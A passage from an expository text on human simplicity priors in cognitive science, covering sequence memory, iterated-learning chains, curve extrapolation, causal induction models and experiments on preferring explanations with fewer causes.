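Memory research can also test for a mental language, because a sequence with a short description should be easier to store. According to *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, few studies of short-term memory had explicitly treated the grouping of items as compression. Fabien Mathy and Jacob Feldman found that people remember lists of digits better when the lists contain rising or falling runs, but they did not say how the compression might work. Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people coloured rings in pairs and found that they recalled colours better when those colours had often been paired, although all the colours were equally common. This is a different kind of compression, because a frequent pair is no simpler to describe than a rare one.

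Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, specified and tested a language that describes sequences built from two items, such as a high and a low tone, using nested repetitions and alternations. For example, AABBAABBAABBAABB becomes "four times: two of one, then two of the other". The complexity of a sequence is a weighted count of the instructions and numbers in its shortest description. In five experiments, people learned a sequence and then tried to spot wrong items. They missed more errors in sequences with longer descriptions and rated these sequences as more complex.

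A rival explanation is that people only learn how often one item follows another. These frequencies predicted performance when Planton and colleagues considered them alone, but they explained much less once description length was included in the analysis. Description length also predicted performance better than six other measures of complexity. These results support a particular language more strongly than the six types of category do, because the rival explanations were compared on many sequences. But participants heard each sequence repeatedly, so the results are mainly about memory, as in the amoeba study.

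Surprise shows more directly what people predict. In *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity while people listened to sequences of 16 sounds. When the sequence was correct, activity increased with description length. The response to a wrong sound was smaller for sequences with longer descriptions, as expected if people predicted these sequences less confidently. Any theory on which complex sequences are harder to learn would also predict weaker surprise, so the result supports the ranking of sequences by description length more than the idea of a mental program. The brain areas involved overlapped much more with those for mental arithmetic than with those for spoken or written language, which suggests that any internal language people use here is not the one they speak.

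## Fitting curves, and reading priors out of chains of learners

Most people continue the series 9, 15, 21 with 27, although other formulas fit these numbers too, including one that gives 149.5. Similarly, many curves can fit the same set of points. The points constrain a curve much more between them than beyond them, so how people extend it depends heavily on their prior over functions (rules that give an output for every input). But extrapolations don't reveal the prior directly. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) calculate that 27 is millions of times more probable than 149.5 even if the rules that produce them have equal priors, because of the Bayesian Occam effect. To isolate the prior, psychologists have passed answers from learner to learner until almost nothing remains of the original data.

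### A chain with two hypotheses

In iterated learning, each learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis and uses it to produce the data for the next learner. The method comes from simulations of how languages change as each generation learns from the last.

Suppose every learner considers only two hypotheses about how two quantities are related, "rising" with a prior of .8 and "falling" with a prior of .2. Each learner sees one observation, which points in the right direction 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of "rising" (its probability after the data) is .72/.74 = .97 for a learner who sees a rise and .08/.26 = .31 for one who sees a fall.

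Suppose also that learners sample, adopting each hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior. A learner whose teacher believes "falling" will usually see a fall, and adopts "rising" with probability .1 × .97 + .9 × .31, or about .37. If the teacher believes "rising", that probability is .91. In a chain that starts with "falling", the probability that a learner believes "rising" is .37 for the first learner, .57 for the second, .68 for the third and .80 for the tenth. In a chain that starts with "rising", it decreases from .91 for the first learner to .80.

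The chain stops at the prior because a learner's posterior, averaged over the data the learner expects, equals the prior. If the prior for "rising" is 80% and 80% of teachers believe it, their data have exactly the frequencies that a learner expects before seeing anything, so 80% of the students will believe "rising" too. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2005 that the same holds for any set of hypotheses, provided that the learners share a prior, are right about how hypotheses produce data, and sample their beliefs from the posterior.

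If learners instead always pick the most probable hypothesis, the chain does not reproduce their prior. With a prior of .8 for "rising", they choose "rising" after a rise and "falling" after a fall, so they copy the observation. Because errors are equally common in both directions, in the long run half of the learners believe each hypothesis. With a prior of .95, they choose "rising" even after a fall, and nobody ever believes "falling" again. *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) relates this kind of chain to expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for finding the best-fitting hypothesis when some data are missing.

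The end of a chain therefore measures the strength of a prior only if people sample from their posterior. It may also reflect how they produce their answers, since biases in both learning and reproduction shape the outcome, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning*.

### Chains that end in rising lines

In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky ran 32 chains of nine psychology students each. On every trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and predicted the height of a vertical one. In the 50 training trials, the student then saw the correct height. The student then completed 50 test trials without feedback, half of them with new bar widths, and the test answers became the next student's training data.

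Eight chains began with a rising line (y = x, on scales from 1 to 100), eight with a falling line (y = 101 − x), eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs. By the end, 28 of the 32 had settled on a rising line, usually within a few generations. Three ended on a falling line and one never settled. All eight chains that began with the falling line passed it on at least once, so students could learn it, but only two ended on it.

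The chains drifted toward rising lines from very different starting points, which is strong evidence that people favour such lines. It is weaker evidence about the exact prior because, as Kalish and his colleagues acknowledged, they would need far more data to confirm that the chains had reached their final state. The drift may also partly reflect memory, since students who forgot some of the 50 pairs may have filled the gaps with whatever was easiest to remember.

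### Why rising lines win

Rising and falling lines both have a slope and an intercept, so a prior that counts parameters favors neither. A prior that counts symbols could favor the rising line, because "y = x" is shorter than "y = 101 − x". But if we measure x downwards from 101, the falling line becomes "y = x" and the rising line becomes "y = 101 − x". Measuring a bar from zero is certainly more natural because of how people think about size, but that has to be built into the hypothesis language before counting symbols.

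If the chains did reach the prior, the 28 rising lines and 3 falling ones imply a preference of about 3.2 bits for rising lines. Leaving out the eight chains that began with a rising line gives 20 to 3, or 2.7 bits. A description language in which a minus sign takes about three bits would reproduce the result, but no one had proposed that figure in advance. In the accompanying simulation, Kalish and his colleagues simply gave the learners a prior centred on the line y = x.

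Description length also has trouble explaining why no chain ended on a flat line, which needs only one parameter and so should beat any sloping line. The students may have assumed that the two bars had to be related, since their task was to predict one from the other. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from understanding the task rather than from the length of the equation.

The preference for rising lines could come from experience, because larger amounts of one thing often go with larger amounts of another, or from a habit of matching long bars with tall ones. Labeling the bars might help distinguish these explanations from one based on description length. If the bars stood for the price of a product and the number sold, people would probably expect a falling line, although the labels wouldn't make its equation any shorter. A prior based only on length might explain why the chains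 ended on straight lines, but it can't explain why the lines rose unless the chosen description language gives rising lines shorter descriptions.

### Chains of categories

Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, applied the method to Shepard's six types of category. Participants saw two amoebas from a category of four and chose among pictures of the 15 categories that contained both. The computer then drew two examples from the chosen category for a later trial, so each person's choices formed separate chains. All the categories had the same size, so the likelihoods were equal and only the prior could make one more probable than another. Unlike in Feldman's amoeba experiment, participants also had to guess from incomplete evidence.

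Griffiths and colleagues estimated the prior from all the choices. The table shows the probability of each type divided by the number of categories it contains, and also lists the lengths in the logical language that includes exclusive-or.

| Type | Prior of the type | Number of categories | Prior of each category | Length with exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | .687 | 6 | .11 | 1 |
| II | .136 | 6 | .023 | 2 |
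| III | .048 | 24 | .0020 | 4 |
| IV | .012 | 8 | .0015 | 5 |
| V | .079 | 24 | .0033 | 3 |
| VI | .039 | 2 | .020 | 3 |

Griffiths and colleagues considered the estimates consistent with how hard people find the types to learn, with the possible exception of type VI. That exception is large, because type VI is the hardest to learn, yet each of its two categories is almost as probable as a type II category and about ten times as probable as a type III one. A second experiment with three examples per trial gave the same order.

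This order fits the language with exclusive-or quite well, although that language fails to predict learning difficulty. The fit is not perfect, because types V and VI have the same length but very different probabilities. The pictures may also have affected the result, because people could recognise the regular pattern of a type VI category without working out a rule. Still, the result suggests that the categories people find hard to learn are not always the ones they think improbable, so learning difficulty is a doubtful measure of the prior.

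The estimated prior also predicted how the mix of types changed along the chains, with a correlation of .997. But the prior had been estimated from the same choices, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The analysis also left out 48 of the 117 participants, who seemed to be answering at random. *Using Category Structures to Test Iterated Learning as a Method for Identifying Inductive Biases* (2008) reports a longer series of experiments by the same researchers.

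### Estimating a prior from people's curves

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions that doesn't depend on a list of formulas. Its main ingredient is a covariance function, or kernel, which specifies how strongly the heights of a curve at two positions tend to go together. In the most common kernel, the correlation between two heights is

exp(−distance² / 2ℓ²)

The length-scale ℓ controls how smooth the curve is. If ℓ is 1, heights at positions 1 unit apart have a correlation of .61, and those 3 units apart have a correlation of .01. With a longer length-scale, heights at distant positions are more strongly correlated and the curve bends more slowly.

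Wilson and colleagues inferred a kernel from the curves people drew. They treated different people's curves for the same data as random samples from one distribution. Suppose three curves deviate from the average curve by 2, 0 and −2 units at one position, and by 1, 0 and −1 units at another. Multiplying each curve's two deviations gives 2, 0 and 2, and the average of these products, about 1.3, is the covariance between the two positions. Repeating this for every pair of positions gives the whole covariance function, which is the kernel.

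However, this calculation describes what people expect after seeing the data. To recover a kernel for the prior, Wilson and colleagues also adjusted a flexible formula for the kernel to make people's extrapolations as probable as possible, given the same data. In a simulation, this method recovered the kernel used to make the predictions, not the different kernel used to generate the data.

Twenty people extended a series of smooth random curves. They expected distant parts of a curve to be more closely related than they were, even when they saw the first curve again after four others. Another 40 people extended a sawtooth and a series of steps. Some continued the pattern, which Gaussian processes with standard kernels mostly failed to do. The evidence about steps is more selective, because the researchers used response time and how much the curve varied to separate the answers that looked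 reasonable from the rest.

Wilson and colleagues then compared people's preferences with the marginal likelihood, the average probability of the data over all the functions that a given length-scale allows. They made four sets of five points, showed seven possible curves for each, and collected 200 rankings. The curve with the highest marginal likelihood got 37% of the first-place votes. The true curve and two smoother alternatives got between 15% and 18% each, and the three wigglier ones got few. One of the smoother curves had the lowest marginal likelihood.

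The marginal likelihood already includes the Bayesian Occam effect, so these people favoured smooth curves more than that effect can explain. They may have had a prior for long length-scales or given too little weight to the evidence against them, and four small datasets aren't enough to tell which. Wilson and colleagues also found that picking the length-scale with the highest marginal likelihood tends to give curves that are too smooth, and people preferred even smoother ones.

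### Too simple or too complex?

Showing all the points at once removes the need to remember them. In *Simplicity Bias in the Estimation of Causal Functions*, Little and Shiffrin (2009) gave five graduate students 108 noisy scatterplots each and asked them to mark 15 points on the curve they thought had produced the data. The true functions included polynomials of degree 1 to 5. According to a statistical model that began with no preference among degrees, three students used mostly straight sloping lines and two used mostly flat ones.

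Little and Shiffrin call the resulting distribution of degrees the students' prior, but it describes their answers after seeing the data. When applied to the data, the same model also selected simple functions for many of the plots, so someone with no simplicity prior could have drawn many simple curves. Two students provide better evidence of a bias towards simplicity, because their curves became more complex as the data did, but by less.

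Johnson, Jin and Keil (2014), in *Simplicity and Goodness-of-Fit in Explanation*, found the opposite error. They showed 75 people scatterplots of 41 points each and asked them to choose among the best-fitting polynomials of degrees 1 to 4. Two standard criteria, which reward fit and penalise parameters, favoured degree 2 for half of the plots and degree 3 for the rest, an average of 2.5. People chose an average degree of 2.72, going too high on the degree 2 plots (2.59) and slightly too low on the degree 3 plots (2.85). Random choices would produce errors in both directions, but not the overall excess.

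In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues kept the curves but changed the points so that the more complex curves fitted very slightly worse. The average choice fell to 2.12, so people did respond to fit. But the straight line was now both the simplest and the best-fitting option, and choosing it every time would have given an average of 1.

A third experiment suggests why they didn't. People rated how closely these curves fitted the points, and they rated straight lines lowest although the lines fitted best. The differences were small, with ratings of about 51 out of 100 for lines and 54 for curves of degree 2 or 3. Johnson and colleagues conclude that people use two opposing shortcuts, treating simple curves as more probable in advance and assuming that complex curves fit better. If so, people's choices understate their simplicity prior, because a mistaken likelihood partly cancels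 it.

A separate group rated how complex the curves looked, with averages of 10 for degree 1 and 52, 64 and 71 for degrees 2, 3 and 4. Each degree adds one parameter, but the average rating rose far more from degree 1, a straight line, to degree 2 than at either later step. Degree is therefore a poor measure of how complex a curve seems to people.

People also differ in the kind of curve they prefer. In *Function estimation*, Little, Shiffrin and Laham (2024) asked 177 psychology students to draw curves for 24 scatterplots. Some drew smooth trends, while others followed the local ups and downs. The smoothness of a student's curves was only moderately consistent from plot to plot, with an average correlation of .23, but even this casts doubt on the assumption in *The Human Kernel* that everyone's curves come from one distribution.

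The students drew wigglier curves with 6 points than with 24. A simplicity prior predicts the reverse, because a few noisy points can't justify a complex curve. Little and colleagues doubt that people were fitting high-degree polynomials, and think that nearby points strongly influenced what they drew. A curve that takes many coefficients to write as a polynomial can come from a very short instruction, such as "join the dots".

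### Curves made from simple parts

Real data often combine several patterns. For example, the number of airline passengers rises over the years and also varies with the seasons. *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes a small grammar of functions with three basic kernels, for straight lines, repeating cycles and smooth curves. Adding or multiplying up to three of them gives more complex patterns. The main alternative tested was a flexible kernel that can approximate the same patterns but doesn't build them from recognisable parts.

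When 52 people chose between three continuations of a curve, they picked the grammar's continuation 69% of the time. But the grammar had also generated the curves, so people could have just recognised the right answer. In a second test, the curves came from the flexible kernel, and 65 people still preferred the grammar's continuation 68% of the time, which is much better evidence of a bias.

In another experiment, 36 people drew the missing parts of curves. In gaps between the data, the grammar's predictions were about as close to the drawings as those of a simple smooth kernel, with average errors of 58 for the grammar and 56 for the kernel. Beyond the data, where a prior should have the most influence, the grammar did better, with an error of 84 compared with the kernel's 98.

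These experiments are better evidence that people use a particular hypothesis language than that they prefer short descriptions. Schulz and colleagues compared curves built from familiar parts with curves that were not, but didn't test whether people prefer a curve with one part to a curve with three when both fit equally well.

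## Learning causes from observed cases

The simplest hypothesis about two kinds of event is that neither affects the other. Each cause that a learner accepts adds a link to the hypothesis, and usually a number for the link's strength. Causal induction means using observed cases to judge whether a link exists and how strong it is. The basic form has one candidate cause, one effect and four counts: how often the effect did and did not occur when the cause was present, and how often it did and did not occur when the cause was absent.

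### A table of sixteen mice

Suppose researchers inject eight mice with a chemical and leave eight others alone. A gene turns on in four of the injected mice and in none of the others. The obvious measure of the chemical's influence is the difference in rates, 4/8 − 0/8 = 0.5. In 1997, the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed another measure, causal power, which is the probability that the cause produces the effect when nothing else does:

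power = (rate with the cause − rate without it) / (1 − rate without it)

Here the power is also 0.5. If the gene turned on in all eight injected mice and in four of the others, the difference would still be 0.5, but the power would be 1. About half of the injected mice would have had the gene on anyway, and the chemical would have turned it on in all the rest.

Both measures estimate the strength of a link and take its existence for granted. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, proposed a measure of the evidence that the link exists, called causal support. It compares two graphs, or diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In the first, only the background (all other causes together) can turn the gene on, with probability w0. In the second, the chemical can also do so, with an independent probability w1, so the gene is on in an injected mouse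 with probability w0 + w1 − w0w1. Causal support is then

log [P(D | link) / P(D | no link)]

where each probability is an average over all strengths between 0 and 1, treated as equally likely in advance.

With each graph's strengths set to their best-fitting values, the counts of 4 and 0 would be about 32 times as probable with the link as without it. The Bayesian Occam effect reduces this ratio to 6 to 1, because the graph with the link has one more adjustable strength.

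The penalty is easiest to see when the gene stays off in all 16 mice. The graph with the link fits this result perfectly if w1 is zero. But the chance that the chemical fails in all eight injected mice is (1 − w1)^8, which averages 1/9 over the possible strengths. The odds are therefore 9 to 1 against the link. The table gives the results of the same formulas for five sets of counts.

| Gene on with chemical | Gene on without | Difference | Power | Odds for the link |
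|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 11.9 to 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 to 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 | undefined | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 9 |

In the first three rows, the difference stays the same and the power falls steadily, but the odds fall and then rise. When the gene never turns on by itself, chance is a poor explanation for its turning on in four injected mice. The last two rows differ because a chemical can have no visible effect on mice whose gene is already on.

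### How well causal support matches people's ratings

Marc Buehner and Cheng had asked people to rate causes from counts like these. Causal support correlated with the ratings at .97, compared with .89 for the difference in rates and .88 for power. It also explained why people gave higher ratings to an ineffective chemical when the gene was usually on without it, a pattern that psychologists had treated as an illusion.

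Griffiths and Tenenbaum then tested whether ratings fall and then rise as the background rate increases, using 108 students and groups of 100 mice. As causal support predicts, the students gave lower ratings when 70 mice showed the effect with the cause and 30 without it than when the counts were 40 and 0 or 100 and 60. Ratings followed the same pattern when the difference was seven mice. When it was two, causal support predicted that ratings would rise with the background rate, but students rated 2 and 0 above 51 and 49. Across the experiment, the correlations with ratings were .95 for causal support, .94 for the difference in rates and .66 for power, so the fall and rise is stronger evidence for causal support than the overall fit is.

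People also take the number of cases into account. In one task, 20 participants ranked studies by how likely the chemical was to have an effect. When the gene turned on in half of the cases with the chemical and none of the cases without it, 17 participants ranked an effect as more likely the larger the study was (2 of 4 against 0 of 4, then 10 of 20 against 0 of 20, then 25 of 50 against 0 of 50). When the gene never turned on, 16 gave the opposite order, ranking an effect as less likely in larger studies. Neither the difference in rates nor power changes with the size of the study.

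These results support the Bayesian Occam effect, but they don't show whether people have a simplicity prior. Causal support starts with even odds between the two graphs, so its penalty on the extra link comes entirely from averaging. A prior against the extra link would lower the log odds by the same amount for every table, which would hardly change the correlations used to measure fit.

### A prior for few, strong causes

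Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, put a preference for simplicity into the prior over strengths. Their "sparse and strong" prior favours causes that are few in number and individually powerful. When the background and the candidate can both produce the effect, the prior is proportional to

e^(−αw0 − α(1 − w1)) + e^(−α(1 − w0) − αw1)

The first term is largest when the candidate always works and the background never does, and the second is largest when the background always works and the candidate never does. With α at 5, the value Lu and colleagues used, either of these cases is about 74 times as probable as two causes that both always work, or two that each work half the time. With α at 0, all strengths are equally probable. For a candidate that prevents the effect, the background must be strong, or there would be nothing to prevent, and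 the candidate is either very strong or useless.

The sparse and strong prior predicts small differences between causes that produce an effect and causes that prevent it. Lu and colleagues asked 74 students how many of 100 DNA strands a protein would switch on or off. Predictions from this prior and from a uniform prior both correlated with the answers at .98, and the uniform prior had a slightly smaller error. But only the sparse and strong prior predicted a difference between producing and preventing, and its predictions correlated with the observed differences at .80. In 114 conditions from earlier experiments, the uniform prior did slightly better, with a correlation of .96 compared with .94. Many of those experiments used vague questions, which may have hidden a subtle effect.

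The advantage was larger when people judged whether a link existed. Fifty-three students rated how likely various minerals were to cause or relieve headaches. The sparse and strong model correlated with their ratings at .92, compared with .70 for causal support. However, Lu and colleagues had added a preference for a strong candidate and had chosen its size to fit these ratings. That preference by itself correlated with the ratings at .90, so the result mostly supports the "strong" part of the model and only slightly supports the "sparse" part.

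The ratings also depended less on the number of cases than causal support predicts. The average rating rose only from 59 to 67 when each group had 64 patients instead of 16. In another experiment, 107 students gave an average confidence rating of 85 out of 100 when all eight patients who took a medicine had headaches and none of the eight others did. With uniform priors, the odds that the medicine causes headaches are about 3,000 to 1 in this case. Students were less confident when 48 of 64 patients had headaches with the medicine and 16 of 64 had them without it, although the odds are then about 4 million to 1. They may have expected real causes to be strong, as Lu and colleagues suggest, or they may have partly judged how strong the link was when asked whether it existed.

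### Estimating the prior from chains of judgments

Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, used iterated learning to estimate the prior without assuming its shape. Participants saw how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene turned on without a protein present, and how many of 16 did with it present. They then estimated the strength of the background causes, as the number of 100 untreated fragments that would have the gene on, and the strength of the protein, as the number of 100 fragments with the gene off that it would turn on. A computer used the two answers to generate the counts for a later trial. Each person completed four chains of 12 steps, which started from strengths of 30% or 70%. There were 216 participants for proteins that turn genes on and 216 for proteins that turn them off.

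The estimates of the protein's strength soon stopped depending on the chain's starting point, and ended at about 80% on average. People expected a strong candidate cause whether the background cause was strong or weak. All four combinations of strengths near 0 and 1 were more probable here than the combinations around them. These included two strong causes, which the sparse and strong prior makes one of the least probable combinations.

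Some of these peaks may come from the method. If every treated fragment has the gene on, someone who just reports the observed rate will answer 100%, and the next set of counts will be the same. Chains could therefore stay at the extremes even if people's priors don't favour them. But copying the observed rate would have left the average strengths near 30% and 70%, so it can't explain why chains from both starting points ended near 80%. The evidence about the background is weaker, because after 12 steps the chains for proteins that turn genes on still averaged 40% or 59%, depending on where they began.

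Yeung and Griffiths tested the estimated prior on a separate set of 810 tables, with 24 judgments for nearly every table. These tables covered the range of plausible counts evenly, whereas earlier researchers had often chosen counts for which their favoured models disagreed. The errors below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Prior | Correlation, producing | Error, producing | Correlation, preventing | Error, preventing |
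|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | .88 | 15.8 | .87 | 17.6 |
| Sparse and strong | .67 | 24.9 | .87 | 18.3 |
| Estimated from chains | .90 | 13.5 | .91 | 13.5 |

The sparse and strong prior worked best with α at 0.5, which makes it almost uniform. This supports the "strong" half of Lu and colleagues' proposal for the candidate cause, but not the "sparse" half when there is one candidate and an unseen background. The uniform prior also performed well, which shows that these judgments depend mostly on the counts.

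Sparseness may matter more when people can see several candidate causes. In a 2001 experiment that Lu and colleagues discuss, four-year-olds learned that toys called "blickets" make a machine go. If a block had started the machine three times in a row, 97% of the children called it a blicket. If it had started the machine only alongside a block that they had already seen work alone, 16% did. The children may have preferred a single cause, or thought that blickets were rare. *Causal competition based on generic priors* predicts more specifically that people will underestimate a moderately strong cause if a strong one also occurs in the same setting, even if the two occur independently. Powell, Merrick and colleagues (2013) reported such competition in *Generic priors yield competition between independently-occurring causes*. Tania Lombrozo's experiments on diseases concern a related preference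 for explaining a single event with fewer causes.

### Strong causes are not the simplest ones

Description length might explain why the estimated prior favours strengths near 0 and 1, since "always" and "never" are shorter than "in 37% of cases". But it can't explain why people expected the candidate cause to be strong, at about 80% on average, because the simplest hypothesis is a strength of zero, meaning no link.

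The stories may have created part of this expectation, because people might assume that scientists test proteins for a good reason. Changing a single word in a story can change what people expect. Lu and colleagues asked 81 volunteers how many of 100 people would have a medical condition before taking a new drug. The average answer was 8 if the drug might produce the condition and 22 if it might prevent it. When a different group of 115 students answered a version about genes, the averages were 25 and 44.

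Yeung and Griffiths also repeated the chains with four other stories and 90 people for each. The stories were about pencils that set off a detector, medicines that cause hormonal imbalance, music that makes dogs wag their tails, and psychics who make molecules emit light. People expected strong candidates in all four. They gave the most extreme strengths for the detector, followed by the medicines, the music and the psychics, although the differences between adjacent stories in this order were not significant. Knowledge of machines, bodies and animals predicts this order, but a prior based on length does not, because "It always works" is equally short in every story.

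But the priors' similarities mattered more than the details of each story. All five estimated priors predicted the judgments about genes better than the uniform prior did, and the one from the story about dogs did best, with an error of 10.6. People evidently generally expect causes to be strong and adjust that expectation to the subject.

### Causes that work only together

The models described so far assume that each cause can produce the effect alone, but in some systems two causes must be present together. Suppose block D never starts the machine by itself, but D and F together do. If one blicket is enough to start the machine, F is a blicket and D is not. If the machine needs two blickets, D and F are both blickets.

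Christopher Lucas and Thomas Griffiths studied how adults learn such rules in *Learning the form of causal relationships using hierarchical bayesian models* (2010). In a hierarchical model, a learner has beliefs about individual blocks and about how blocks in general combine, so experience with some blocks changes what the learner infers about new ones. Their model, which assumed that people initially expect a single cause to be enough to produce an effect, predicted people's judgments better than several alternatives.

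*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared adults with four- and five-year-olds. Some participants saw evidence that individual blocks started the machine, and others saw evidence that it needed a combination. Everyone then saw new blocks in a pattern that fitted either rule, judged which blocks were blickets and chose blocks to start the machine. Alison Gopnik recounts in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that both age groups initially thought the combination rule less likely. Children and adults did equally well when single blocks were enough, but children were much better at applying the combination rule after seeing evidence for it.

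A difference in priors could produce this result. Suppose that A fails alone, C fails alone, and then A and C together start the machine. A reliable machine that needs both blocks would always behave this way. Under the single-block rule, the sequence has a probability of 1/4 if A is a blicket that works half the time and C is an ordinary block. The evidence favours the combination rule by 4 to 1. A learner who started at 2 to 1 against that rule now favours it by 2 to 1, while one who started at 10 to 1 against it still prefers the single-block rule by 2.5 to 1.

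Simplicity alone probably does not explain the adults' stronger prior. "At least one blicket" and "at least two blickets" are about equally long. The single-block rule would be shorter in a language that describes each block's influence separately, but there is no obvious reason why that language should apply more strongly to adults than to children. Experience is a more direct explanation, because adults have used many more switches, keys and buttons that work alone. *Learning to Learn Causal Models* (Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2010) describes how a hierarchical learner can use what several causal systems have in common to learn the next one faster. The same process would make an unusual system harder to learn.

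In a 2017 study by Gopnik and others, younger children outperformed both adolescents and adults on a task with objects. According to *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, they did so because they were more willing to try different strategies. Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas consider two explanations for why younger learners can be more open-minded in *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)*. One is that growing knowledge makes people less open to new ideas, and the other is that young minds are naturally more flexible and exploratory. The children's willingness to try different strategies fits the second explanation, but it also fits the first, because adults with a strong learned prior would stick to the familiar strategy.

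Gopnik and colleagues found the same pattern with low-income children and adults in Peru, so it isn't limited to wealthy Americans. In a similar task about people's behaviour, younger learners were again better at using evidence for an unlikely hypothesis. Adults tend to explain behaviour by personality, especially in Western cultures, and because this bias varies with culture, it is probably at least partly learned.

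The evidence therefore favors experience over simplicity as the source of the adult prior, although the two often lead to the same expectations. Children also began by expecting single causes to suffice, so they may have an early preference for simple rules that experience later strengthens. A stricter test would raise the proportion of machines that need two blocks while keeping the descriptions of both rules the same. If adults came to expect combinations from new machines as readily as they now expect single causes, a fixed simplicity prior would have little left to explain.

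## Choosing between simple and complex explanations

Someone explaining an event often already knows its possible causes. A doctor, for example, knows which diseases can cause a fever and only has to decide which of them a patient has. Causal support doesn't help with that choice, because the causal links are not in doubt. Competing explanations differ in how many of the possible causes they include, and most psychologists who study such choices measure an explanation's simplicity by counting its causes.

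### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine being doctors on the planet Zorg. Their patient, an alien called Treda, has purple spots and sore minttels, an invented body part. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. Nothing else causes either symptom. When students chose the most satisfying explanation from a list of single diseases and pairs, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

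Someone who cared only about probability could also have chosen the single disease. If each disease affects one alien in ten and the diseases are independent, an alien has Tritchet's syndrome with probability 1/10 and both of the other diseases with probability 1/100. Of the students who chose one disease, 39% wrote that it was more probable, another 39% wrote that it was enough to explain the symptoms, and 17% mentioned simplicity.

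Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how common each disease was. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, while the numbers for the other two diseases varied across eight versions, with 18 students for each. In one version, the numbers were 225 and 210. If the diseases are independent, about 63 aliens have both (225 × 210 / 750), so the pair is slightly more probable than Tritchet's syndrome.

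Overall, 71% of students chose the single disease. The table compares the choices in five of the versions with two predictions. Both assume probability matching, meaning the share of students who choose an explanation equals its probability. The first uses only the frequencies, and the second also multiplies the odds for the single disease by 4.

| Probability of one disease : two | Chose one disease | Frequencies alone | With a prior of 4 to 1 |
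|---|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| 9 : 10 | 89% | 47% | 78% |
| 2 : 3 | 61% | 40% | 73% |
| 1 : 2 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 : 10 | 39% | 9% | 29% |

The second prediction is much closer in every version but the first. It is still too low in the last version, where over a third of the students chose an explanation that was one-tenth as probable as the alternative.

### A biased prior or neglected evidence?

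The students may have favoured the single disease from the start, or they may have paid too little attention to the frequencies. Lombrozo separated these possibilities with a logistic regression:

ln(odds of choosing one disease) = constant + slope × ln(probability of one disease / probability of two)

Perfect matching gives a constant of 0 and a slope of 1. An extra prior of 4 to 1 raises the constant by ln 4, or 1.39, and does not change the slope. Neglecting the frequencies lowers the slope. With a slope of 0.5, for example, odds of 10 to 1 have the effect of only about 3.2 to 1, the square root of 10. Neglect pulls choices towards 50%, but it cannot make most people choose the less probable explanation. When the pair was slightly more probable, at 9 to 10, 89% still chose the single disease, so neglect alone cannot explain their choices.

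The size of the fitted constant was 1.3, which corresponds to a prior of about 4 to 1 (95% confidence interval for the prior: 2.3 to 6). The slope was 0.8 and did not differ significantly from 1, but with so few students per version, some neglect remains possible. Together, the two fitted values predict that 37% will choose the single disease at odds of 1 to 10, which is closer to the actual 39% than the prediction from the prior alone.

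Each student made only one choice, so the results don't show that each had a prior of 4 to 1. About half justified their choice by probability, and these students chose two diseases more often in versions where the pair was more probable. The share who appealed to simplicity, or said that one disease was enough, was about the same in every version. The group may therefore have combined people who followed the frequencies with people who ignored them, and a prior of 4 to 1 might describe none of them.

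"Prior" is also a slightly odd name for this preference. The frequencies already give the probability of each explanation before anyone sees the symptoms, and both explanations make the symptoms certain, so an ideal reasoner who believed the frequencies would have no further reason to favour the single disease. The 4 to 1 ratio measures a bias, expressed as prior odds, rather than a sensible guess about diseases of unknown frequency.

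### Telling people how common the pair is

The bias largely disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for people. At odds of 2 to 3, she told one group that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, and only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% before. A second group did not get this number but was asked for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one, and 46% chose the single disease, which is not significantly below 61%. The missing number therefore seems to have mattered more than the wording of the question.

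A fixed preference for fewer causes should have persisted despite this change. People seem instead to rely on simplicity when they find it hard to judge how probable a combination is. In the experiment with eight versions, 69% of students showed they could work out such a probability by correctly answering a separate question about two events occurring together, but they were hardly more likely than the others to choose the pair (a correlation of .09). The correlation was .51 among students asked to choose the most likely explanation, perhaps because that wording reminded them to calculate.

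### Counting only unexplained causes

Counting causes becomes ambiguous when one cause produces another. Pacer and Lombrozo's *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017) compared two ways of counting, using alien diseases that I will call H, T and M.

In the chain version, H can cause T, and T causes the symptoms. In the fork version, H can cause T and M, which produce the symptoms only when both are present. The diseases T and M can also arise without H. Participants chose between an explanation that included H and one that ruled it out.

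| Version | Count | With H | Without H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | All diseases | 2 | 1 |
| Chain | Unexplained diseases | 1 | 1 |
| Fork | All diseases | 3 | 2 |
| Fork | Unexplained diseases | 1 | 2 |

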